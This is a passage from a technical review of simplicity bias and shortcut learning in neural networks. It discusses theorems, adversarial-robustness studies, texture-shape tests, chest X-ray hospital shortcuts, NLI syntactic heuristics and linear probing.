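*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) instead models training as a competition between a core and a spurious subnetwork. The spurious one learns faster in proportion to $2\alpha-1$, where $\alpha$ is the majority share. The same factor appears in the XOR model, where the shortcut's initial push is proportional to $\tfrac12-q$. At the start of training, the expected loss falls on the majority and rises on the minority. But the features in the paper's model differ in strength, not complexity, so it adds little about simplicity itself.

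### Boolean features in experiments

Qiu and colleagues had already observed most of this behaviour in 2024, using harder features. A linear shortcut and an XOR signal are parities of one and two bits, the easiest case of their design. Their formula for the first gradient step in that case gives the shortcut an advantage of order $\sqrt n$ for $n$ input bits, which matches the head start in the XOR theorem.

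In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual hidden units. The core feature was a parity of 10 bits, and the spurious feature, a parity of 4 other bits, agreed with it 90% of the time. Some units learned the spurious bits early and stayed with them. Others had no particular focus on the spurious bits at first and slowly came to concentrate on the core bits. The network thus learned the core feature mainly through units that had not learned the spurious one.

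The shortcut also persisted after the network had learned the core feature well. The output weights of the units encoding the shortcut stayed stable, especially when the shortcut agreed with the label very often. Qiu and colleagues suggest that training time rises sharply at high correlations partly because these units are hard to unlearn.

The timing was different when both features were staircase functions, the spurious one over 7 bits and the core one over 14. Each staircase has easy early terms, so the network learned parts of both at the same time. This is a problem for methods that stop training early and assume the network has learned only the shortcut by then. It also limits what one can infer from the XOR theorem, since XOR has no easier part to learn first. A bird's shape may well be more like a staircase, with colours and edges that help a network learn it.

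### What the theorems share, and their distance from practice

The analyses of LSN, XOR and parities find much the same mechanism. A simple feature moves randomly initialized units in a useful direction from the first step, while a complex feature can do so only once some units have begun to represent it. This difference is large in high dimensions. The mechanism gives simplicity a causal role, which it did not have in the fixed-kernel theory of gradient starvation.

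The theorems support this role to different degrees, because some give the simple feature other advantages.

| Theorem | Point in training | Other advantages of the simple feature |
|---|---|---|
| LSN | just before the loss reaches zero | twice the gap between classes |
| Independent features | limit of endless training | at least twice the gap |
| Early clustering | until weights reach ordinary size | does not rank features by simplicity |
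| XOR with a linear shortcut | about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps | none, and it is slightly less predictive |

The XOR theorem is the best evidence that simplicity matters by itself. The results also suggest that it matters a great deal whether the shortcut is perfect. The network in Morwani and colleagues' theorem has a perfect shortcut and never uses the complex features, even after endless training. In the XOR simulations and the parity experiments, the shortcut was imperfect, and the network ended up using the core feature when given enough fresh data. None of the theorems describes ordinary training, in which a network reuses a limited set of examples and can memorize the minority examples instead of learning the rule that covers them.

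Deeper networks are another gap. Morwani and colleagues point out that researchers understand less about how these train, and LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that even a third layer would be hard to analyze. LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis also assumes Boolean inputs and a single shortcut, whereas a photograph may contain several.

The hardest step is applying these definitions of simplicity to natural images. In the theorems with a linear shortcut, the simple feature is a linear function of the input. Neither a forest nor a bird is a linear function of pixels, so the theorems don't predict which one a deep network should learn first. Pretraining adds another difficulty, because the head start depends on random initial weights, and a pretrained network may already represent both. The closest match to practice is a small network trained on frozen, pretrained features, as in Morwani and colleagues'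 experiments. There, one could test whether the background has a head start by measuring how strongly the background and the bird each push the new units at the first training step.

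## Evidence on adversarial vulnerability

On the datasets that Shah and colleagues built, simplicity bias makes networks vulnerable by shrinking their margin. But several theorems show that the same vulnerability can arise when no feature is simpler than the others, and some of the networks in those theorems use every available feature.

### A worked margin

In LMS-5, opposite classes are 0.2 apart on each of the 50 coordinates, so a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate has a margin of 0.1. A second classifier could score each coordinate by its distance from the nearest boundary point on that coordinate, with a plus sign in positive bands and a minus sign in negative ones, and add up the 50 scores. For a positive example, every score is at least 0.1, so the total is at least 5. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the total by at most

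$$\sum_i|\delta_i|\le\sqrt{50}\,\|\delta\|,$$

so it needs a length of at least $5/\sqrt{50}\approx0.71$ to change the prediction. That is $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven, times the margin of the first classifier, so the $\sqrt d$ advantage of combining two-valued features also holds for slabs.

This calculation assumes that every example contains every feature and that the features have similar margins. If the other 49 coordinates had margins of only 0.001, using them could raise the margin from 0.1 to at most 0.1002.

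### Universal perturbations

Shah and colleagues tested the argument with universal perturbations, which add the same vector to every input. For LMS-5, 99.6% of the perturbation's size was in the linear coordinate. For MS-(5,7), 99.9% was in the 5-slab coordinate, and for a DenseNet121 trained on MNIST-CIFAR, 99.3% was in the digit. On the synthetic data, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had nearly the same universal perturbation. Shah and colleagues take this to explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another, since the same features are simple for different networks.

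These percentages mostly confirm the shuffling tests. If a network's output depends on one coordinate, an attacker gains nothing by changing the others.

The perturbations in LMS-5 also differ from typical adversarial examples. To change a prediction, the attacker has to move the linear coordinate into the other class's range, where it indicates the wrong label. An adversarial perturbation of a photograph usually leaves its colours, background and shapes looking the same. A network that recognized swans only by their whiteness should be hard to fool without visibly changing the colour. Extreme simplicity bias better explains the reverse failure, which Shah and colleagues also mention, where a change to the image alters its true class but not the prediction.

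### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the training examples with perturbed versions that raise the loss. These are usually found by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed size limit. Adversarial training penalizes small margins, so one might expect it to make a network use more features.

Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on 20-dimensional data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. They gave the 7-slabs, the more complex features, three times the margin of the 5-slabs. As a result, a classifier that used all 20 coordinates could withstand perturbations of length 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the 5-slabs. Networks 1,000 units wide reached perfect robust accuracy against perturbations of length up to 0.25, using several 5-slabs and no 7-slabs. At 0.30 and above, training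 failed and accuracy fell to 50%, and doubling the width did not help.

Adversarial training therefore didn't overcome the bias, but the experiment is less conclusive than it looks. Below 0.30, the 5-slabs were enough to achieve the robustness required in training, so the networks didn't have to use the 7-slabs. Above 0.30, the 7-slabs were necessary, but the networks learned nothing, possibly because of a general difficulty in optimization.

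On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training with a budget of 0.3 per pixel raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. One column of their table seems to be mislabelled. It gives about 50% accuracy with randomized photographs, even for the ordinary networks that ignored photographs in every other test. The figures would make sense if the digits had been randomized instead. Even so, a budget of 0.3 is about ten times what researchers normally use on CIFAR-10. An attacker with that budget may be able to erase most of the difference between a car and a truck, in which case a robust classifier should ignore the photograph too.

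Adversarial training works better in linear models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that in adversarial logistic regression, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the largest robust margin. This doesn't contradict the slab experiment, because a linear model has no complex features to leave unused. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimizer and the architecture can each bias adversarial training in ways that significantly affect robustness.

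### Theorems on non-robust networks

Several theorems show that gradient training can choose a fragile network when a robust one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly orthogonal points of length $\sqrt d$. They start from a known result about gradient flow on the logistic loss. Once the network fits the data, its weights $\theta$ converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

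$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for all } i.$$

Their simplest example has $d$ training points, one on each axis, with half in each class. A robust network can give each point its own hidden unit, with input weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1, so that the unit responds only near that point. Changing a prediction then takes a perturbation of at least $\sqrt d/2$, which is 50 when $d=10{,}000$. Halving the input weights and removing the biases gives a second network with the same outputs on the training points. Its weights are smaller, so it does better on the minimization problem. But each point now lies on the boundary where every other unit starts to respond, so a small perturbation can slightly activate all $d/2$ units of the opposite class. A perturbation of length $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ turns an output of 1 into −1, whatever the dimension.

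Under the general theorem, a perturbation along a single direction, $\sum_i y_ix_i$, changes the prediction on every training point. For $m$ points in $d$ dimensions, with reasonably balanced classes, the perturbation has length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The theorem covers only training points and requires fewer of them than dimensions. In experiments with more points than dimensions, one small perturbation still changed the predictions for all the points on the margin, which were at least 92% of the training set.

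The adversarial vulnerability that Vardi and colleagues describe comes from maximizing the margin relative to the size of the weights, not from the simplicity of features. Their experiments used random labels, so there was no feature to learn.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to test points and large training sets by assuming that the data form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres. They prove that the trained network generalizes well but is vulnerable to a perturbation that depends only on the data distribution, so the same perturbation works on different examples and networks. This vulnerability arises even though no cluster is simpler than another, so universal and transferable perturbations are not distinctive evidence of simplicity bias.

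A short calculation shows why these networks are fragile. Suppose there are $k$ clusters with orthogonal centres $\mu_j$ of length $\sqrt d$ and labels $y_j$. A classifier that adds up all the centres, $w=\sum_j y_j\mu_j$, gives a point at centre $j$ a score of size $d$. The length of $w$ is $\sqrt{kd}$, so the point's distance from the boundary is

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}}=\sqrt{\frac dk}.$$

Opposite centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so a boundary halfway between them would be $\sqrt{d/2}$ from each. In LMS-5, combining features increases the margin because every example contains all of them. Here each example contains only one feature, so responding to the others adds nothing to that example's score and gives an attacker more directions in which to perturb it.

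Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study data with $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. They prove that when the output weights are fixed and the input weights start very small, gradient descent leads each hidden unit to represent the average of all the cluster centres in its class. The resulting network has nearly perfect accuracy on clean data but nearly zero accuracy under perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. A network with a separate unit for each cluster could withstand perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, but the same averaging appeared in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

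Of these theorems, Li and colleagues' is the most plausibly about simplicity, because the averaged classifier is close to linear while the robust one needs a boundary with many pieces. But the averaged classifier, though simple as a whole function, still uses every feature, which is the opposite of the extreme simplicity bias on slabs. The proof also tracks how the units change during training as all the clusters in a class influence them about equally, and doesn't compare the complexity of the two solutions.

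### Changing labels or activations

Li and colleagues also prove that the same training method produces a robust network if the labels identify the cluster and not just the class. A fragile network could also classify every cluster correctly, but gradient descent doesn't produce one. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging the ten classes into two groups of five. When scored on the two groups, ResNet-18s trained on the original ten labels were more robust than those trained only on the two groups. This fits the theory, though more detailed labels could help a network in other ways.

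Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-class labels and change the activation function. Their hidden unit computes

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$, this is an ordinary ReLU unit. With larger $p$, a unit responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights. At the start of training, all the clusters that activate an ordinary unit therefore pull on it equally, while the nearest cluster pulls most strongly on a unit with $p=3$, which tends to specialize.

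For $K$ clusters with centres of length 1, the averaged classifier fails at perturbations just above $1/\sqrt K$, which is 0.1 for 100 clusters, while the specialized classifier fails just above $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$. Min and Vidal prove these limits for classifiers they construct by hand. They conjecture that training finds the averaged classifier when $p=1$ and the specialized one when $p$ is at least 3 but not too large. Li and colleagues prove the $p=1$ case for fixed output weights. For larger $p$, Min and Vidal give a partial analysis and simulations in which the units specialized.

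This result shows that gradient training can be biased towards robustness when the architecture suits the data. Larger $p$ also made networks more robust at classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, but the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't fully explain this improvement.

### Predictive features that people don't notice

Ilyas and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain non-robust features, which predict the label well on ordinary data but which a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these features, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to discourage it from using them. To support this, they perturbed images until a network assigned them to a wrong class, then relabelled the images with that class. A new network trained only on these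 apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary test images well above chance.

On this account, a network is vulnerable because it uses fragile features that an ideal robust classifier would ignore, whereas Shah and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the network ignoring features that would make it more robust. They nevertheless suggest that simplicity can explain why networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones. This explanation would require the non-robust features to be simpler.

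Whether non-robust features are simple depends on how simplicity is measured. Suppose each of an image's 3,072 pixel values shifts by 0.05 in a direction set by the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1. A single value barely predicts the label, but a weighted sum of all of them classifies 99.7% of images correctly. An attacker who moves every value by 0.1 the other way reduces accuracy to 0.3%. This feature is linear and non-robust, but a person would probably not see it.

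This feature is as simple as possible when measured by its number of linear pieces. It also has low total variation, since the score only rises or only falls along a straight line between any two images. But its description may be long. If the direction of the shift varies at random from one value to the next, recording the directions alone takes 3,072 bits, while naming a single value takes 12. How easily one could decode the feature from an untrained network depends on the architecture. Simplicity bias could therefore favour some non-robust features, but Shah and colleagues' experiments don't measure how simple such features are in natural images.

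The two explanations may also be connected. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many localized features, each fairly robust, into a single non-robust feature.

### Smooth functions and small feature sets

A preference for smooth functions should make a network more robust. If a function's slope never exceeds $L$, a perturbation of length $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$, so a lower $L$ limits the effect of an attack. The LMS-5 example shows how this fits with the margin argument. A classifier that uses one coordinate needs a slope of 10 to go from −1 to 1 across a gap of 0.2. One that uses all 50 coordinates has a gap of at least 1.41, so a slope of about 1.4 is enough. The second function is flatter but has more linear pieces, because it has to change direction several times along each slab coordinate. Simplicity bias would therefore favour using every coordinate if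 it were a preference for low slopes, but only one if it were a preference for few pieces.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) test larger networks in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They fine-tuned CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, on CIFAR-10 using activation functions of varying smoothness. A lower $\beta$ gives a smoother activation and, by their frequency-based measure, a stronger simplicity bias. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on clean images and under five attacks.

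| $\beta$ | Clean | PGD | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.0% | 41.2% | 53.9% | 88.3% | 27.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.9 | 96.2% | 40.7% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 23.2% | 17.8% |
| 0.8 | 96.4% | 28.1% | 50.1% | 87.0% | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| 0.7 | 96.7% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 86.3% | 17.7% | 3.6% |

The smoothest network was the most accurate on clean images and the least robust under every attack. When Chang and colleagues strengthened the bias in a vision transformer by rescaling its normalization layers, accuracy under PGD fell from 32.5% to 17.3%. A ResNet-101 became slightly more robust to PGD at $\beta=0.9$ before getting worse.

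This is compatible with greater smoothness because the measure describes average behaviour. Chang and colleagues record how much the output varies along paths between natural images, whereas an attacker looks for the steepest direction at a single image. A network can therefore become smoother on average without becoming flatter in that direction.

The attacks themselves are another reason for caution. BIM takes repeated gradient steps, like PGD, and had the same budget, yet it did far less damage than the single-step FGSM. At least one attack was therefore much weaker than it could have been, and the figures may overstate some networks' robustness more than others'. Smoother activations might also give the attacker more useful gradients without making the network more fragile. Consistent with this, perturbations computed on the smoothest ResNet-50 transferred slightly better to a ResNet-101,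 reducing its accuracy to 53.5% instead of 55.3%. However, better gradients can't explain the Pixle results, because Pixle uses only the network's output scores, and the ResNet-50's accuracy under it still fell from 15.6% to 3.6% with smoother activations.

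## Observation of models trained on natural data

Experimenters built a simple shortcut into the data for the slab, parity and digit experiments. The claim that simplicity bias causes reliance on spurious features also requires those features to be simpler than core ones in ordinary photographs, scans and text. Many studies find that networks rely on spurious features in such data, but few measure how simple those features are.

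### Backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 1,200 Waterbirds images. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the networks did better on images where bird and background agreed and much worse where they conflicted. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier changed far less. Networks trained to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA showed the same pattern, with smiles in place of the background.

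The networks therefore relied on the background more than its predictivity justifies, but this could happen without any preference for simple functions. The optimal classifier can recognize a waterbird without training, while the network has to learn to do so from 1,200 images. Suppose it learns to recognize the type of bird 85% of the time and the background nearly always. The bird type it recognizes then matches the label about 84% of the time, so a background with a predictivity of 90% predicts the label better. This problem is probably worse for attractiveness, which is subjective and so harder to learn than a smile.

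Hermann and colleagues then altered the images to find out what makes the background so easy to use. The networks classified conflicting images by the bird more often when the bird was larger, or when the background was partly missing, grey, noisy, or blurred.

Bird size and missing patches change the area of each feature, not its complexity. Greying the background tests simplicity more directly, because colour was the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks. But greying a forest or lake also removes information, so it may make the background less reliable as well as less simple. The effect of blurring suggests that the networks used more than broad patches of colour.

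### Texture and shape in ImageNet models

The best-known claim about feature preferences in natural images is that ImageNet models favour texture over shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

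The preference for texture needn't come from simplicity, because texture predicts ImageNet classes well. A network that combines evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels has the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. That network chose the shape over the texture 81% of the time.

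They did not measure whether texture is simpler than shape. Hermann and Lampinen found texture harder to decode than shape from untrained networks. By their measure, a texture bias therefore favours the more complex feature, even though texture may seem simpler because it needs only local information. Their images were synthetic, and the order could be different for photographs.

Later work disputes the texture bias. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the images with conflicting shape and texture cues show the texture in the background as well as on the object, and that the texture often comes with colours and contours. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture substantially raised shape scores across 86 networks. This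 result fits the evidence that networks favour whichever feature covers more of the image.

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, rather than setting two features against each other. They shuffled the image in a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and in a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

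| Observer or network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The comparison between columns is weaker evidence than it looks because the manipulations differ in strength. By their measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares. Comparing rows is safer because every network saw the same altered images. The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, yet the one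 with modern training kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

The result of the original test also depends on how it is scored. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks gave the shape's class as their top answer for 4% of the conflicting images and the texture's class for 21%. Restricting the possible answers to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Among answers that matched either shape or texture, the share matching shape therefore rose from 16% to 40% for the same networks and images.

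Kim and colleagues built a test from classes that people and networks can recognize by shape alone or by texture alone. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the images whose shape and texture conflict. This test presents the cues separately, so it measures how well a network recognizes each one. A network could recognize both equally well and still classify by texture when they conflict.

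The dispute is therefore about which feature networks use, and none of these tests measures the complexity of either feature. Reliance also varies with the task, which a fixed preference for one kind of feature wouldn't explain. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 in the same basic way on other kinds of images, it depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in satellite and aerial ones.

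### Feature complexity inside a trained network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured complexity directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer, each a direction in the space of activations. They then tested how well a linear decoder could recover each feature $z$ from every earlier layer. With $I_\ell(z)$ for the information the decoder recovers from layer $\ell$, the complexity of the feature is

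$$K(z)=1-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z).$$

A feature is simple if it is easy to decode after the first few layers, and complex if it becomes decodable only near the end of the network.

The simplest features included detectors for sky, sea, lines and watermarks, and the most complex included detectors for ears, whiskers and insect legs. These examples are some of the most direct support for the premise that spurious features are simpler, since sky and watermarks are typical shortcuts while ears and whiskers are parts of the animal. But Fel and colleagues chose them from 30 groups of features to illustrate the range of complexity, and did not label the 10,000 features as core or spurious. Labeling the features and comparing the distribution of complexity in each category would test the premise much better.

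Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5. By the end, the simpler features generally contributed more to the network's outputs. Fel and colleagues measured importance as a feature's average contribution, which may favour features that occur in many kinds of image, such as sky, over those found in few ImageNet classes, such as whiskers.

After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), important features were not especially simple. Over the rest of training, the most important 1% of features became simpler because earlier layers learned to extract them. Some features may therefore be simple by this measure because the network relies on them, which is the reverse of the usual explanation that networks rely on features because they are simple. The early scores are less certain, since the measure can overstate a feature's complexity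 before the layers have learned to extract it efficiently.

### Groups of unequal difficulty

A preference for what is easy could also harm some groups of examples even when the data contain no spurious feature. In *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, Bell and Sagun (2022) measured the accuracy gap between two groups when a network trains on each group separately and when it trains on both together. Their amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first, so a value above 1 means that joint training widens the gap.

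One study built balanced tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, by combining an easy pair of classes with a hard pair. In one task, the easy pair was flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard pair was medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network learned the easy pair faster, and its test accuracy on the hard pair stayed lower than with separate training on that pair. Over 30 such tasks, the amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much smaller network.

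The pattern also appeared in data about people, though less consistently. Bell and Sagun trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from face photographs, with equal numbers of images and matching age distributions for each annotated race. Joint training widened most of the gaps between faces annotated as Black and the other groups, but produced smaller gaps than expected between faces annotated as white and each other group.

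In this study, a group is simple if a network classifies it accurately after training on it alone. This measures how hard the group is to classify, which can also depend on blurred images or ambiguous labels. Bell and Sagun also added a penalty that pushes the slope of the network's output towards a chosen value, with low values favouring simpler functions. The amplification factor fell below 1 at every value they tried, including the low ones. This fits poorly with the idea that a preference for smooth functions causes the amplification, because strengthening that preference should have increased it.

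### Chest X-rays and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from each of the other two sources.

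The hospital is therefore a good predictor by itself. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every positive image ranks above every negative one. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Networks trained to identify the source of an image were right more than 99.9% of the time.

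Zech and colleagues also changed the strength of the shortcut. When they selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at NIH and Mount Sinai, the network performed about as well on images from Indiana as on its own test data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one as at the other, the network performed better on images from those two sources but not on images from Indiana.

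This is strong evidence that the networks used the source of the image, but weak evidence for simplicity bias. With pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2%, knowing that an image came from Mount Sinai multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 43, so a classifier without simplicity bias should use the source too. Zech and colleagues showed that the source is easy to detect, but didn't compare its complexity with that of the signs of pneumonia.

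Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar failure in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks were accurate on images from sources they had trained on and poor on images from new ones. Ben Ahmed and colleagues attribute the gap to features such as differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning. Those features may well be simpler than signs of disease, but the gap would look the same if the networks relied on them only because they were more predictive in the training data.

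### Syntactic shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three shortcuts for this task:

- **Lexical overlap** assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the lawyer followed the judge" would imply "the judge followed the lawyer".
- **Subsequence** assumes that it implies any unbroken string of its words, so "the judge near the lawyer slept" would imply "the lawyer slept".
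- **Constituent** assumes that it implies any complete phrase within it, so "if the lawyer slept, the judge left" would imply "the lawyer slept".

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) introduced HANS, a test set for natural language inference on which simple shortcuts often fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. BERT, a leading language model at the time, did very poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, a standard inference dataset.

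Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, ask why BERT would use a rule as weak as lexical overlap. About 10% of MNLI's training examples with lexical overlap are not true implications, so they contradict the shortcut. BERT's representations also contain better information, since earlier researchers could decode who did what to whom from them with more than 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues suggest that reliance on a spurious feature depends on how easily the model can extract each feature and how many training examples contradict the spurious one.

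The measure of ease of extraction was description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the inputs. The sender trains a model on the labels sent so far and uses it to encode the next batch. A feature that the model learns quickly therefore has a short description.

In a first experiment, a small recurrent network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which was just as easy to extract, the network ignored the spurious feature once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the training examples contradicted the spurious feature.

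Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They generated the sentences from templates, with 20 combinations of core and spurious features. One core feature was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious features included sentence length and particular words. For each combination, they recorded the smallest share of training examples that had to contradict the spurious feature for the model to become nearly perfect. The easier the core feature was to extract compared with the spurious one, the fewer of these examples the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract, the models could learn it even if the two features always occurred together in training.

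This study comes closer than the others to testing the causal claim, because Lovering and colleagues measured both features separately and used the comparison to predict reliance. They note that the correlation doesn't establish causation. They estimated description length by training the same kind of model on one feature at a time, so the result may only mean that a model uses whichever feature it learns faster. They also planted the features in artificial sentences and did not measure lexical overlap in MNLI itself, so the original failure remains a plausible but untested example of the pattern.

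*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* applies the same measure to models trained by reward. In its toxicity task, the spurious features took between 0.3 and 3.4 times as many bits to describe as the core features. A spurious feature can therefore be harder to extract than a core feature, and researchers who assume it is always easier may misidentify the cause of a failure.

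### What each study measures

| Study | Spurious feature | What it establishes about simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues, natural images | background, smile | effects of area, colour and detail, with no complexity score |
| Geirhos, Burgert and Kim, each with colleagues | texture, where it misleads | nothing directly |
| Fel and colleagues | none labelled | complexity of learned features, by layer |
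| Bell and Sagun | none | accuracy after separate training |
| Zech and colleagues | hospital | the hospital is easy to detect |
| McCoy and colleagues | three syntactic shortcuts | nothing directly |
| Lovering and colleagues | cues planted in sentences | description length of both features |

Both Fel's and Lovering's measures depend on the network, and neither study applies its measure to a known pair of core and spurious features in natural data. One could do this with the chest X-rays by comparing the number of bits needed to describe the hospital with the number needed to describe the diagnosis, using equal numbers of images for each.

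### Scale and pretraining

Large pretrained vision models seem to use features more like people do. In the suppression tests, CLIP was closest to people in every column of the results table. Kim and colleagues also found a significant preference for shape in every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they tested. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions.

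Scale may not explain these gains. DeiT has the same number of parameters as the CLIP model and was trained only on ImageNet, but it kept 73.0% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, close to CLIP's 75.8%. Better training alone raised ResNet-50's figure from 27.6% to 61.8%. Bell and Sagun isolated one kind of scale by widening ResNet-18, and the amplification factor fell almost to 1, but they used balanced groups, so the result may not apply to data with a strong shortcut. A model that prefers shape can also still rely on shortcuts, since the shape of a boat in the background can be as misleading as the texture of water.

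Pretraining has a clearer effect on which features are easy to extract. BERT and T5 learned all 20 of Lovering and colleagues' core features when tested on them alone, while a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors learned only 11. Both pretrained models still relied on spurious features that were much easier to extract than the core ones. Hermann and colleagues found a similar result when they froze an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only its last layer on Waterbirds. Pretraining helped, but changes to the background still affected how much the network relied on the bird.

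However, ease of extraction doesn't fully determine how much a model relies on a feature, because a model can represent a shortcut more clearly while using it less. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) finds that training a model to avoid shortcuts such as lexical overlap can make them easier to extract from its representations.

These correlations are weak evidence about today's language models, because BERT, T5 and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller. If pretraining helps mainly by making core features easier to extract, it should help least on tasks whose core features are rare in the pretraining data. For example, a network pretrained on general photographs learns a good deal about birds but very little about pneumonia.

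## Probing whether the complex feature is absent or unused

If shuffling a core feature doesn't change a network's predictions, the network may never have learned the feature, or it may have learned it but given it too little weight in the output. The first problem would require training the whole network differently, while changing the last layer should be enough to fix the second.

### Retraining the last layer

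The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so it only computes weighted sums of the activations in the layer below. This makes it possible to test the two explanations:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Run new images through the network and record the activations just below the output.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the core feature from these activations.
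4. Measure its accuracy on other images.

Researchers call this linear probing. In last-layer retraining, the new classifier predicts the label and replaces the old output layer. The spurious feature must not be correlated with the label in the step 3 images, or the new classifier could rely on that feature too.

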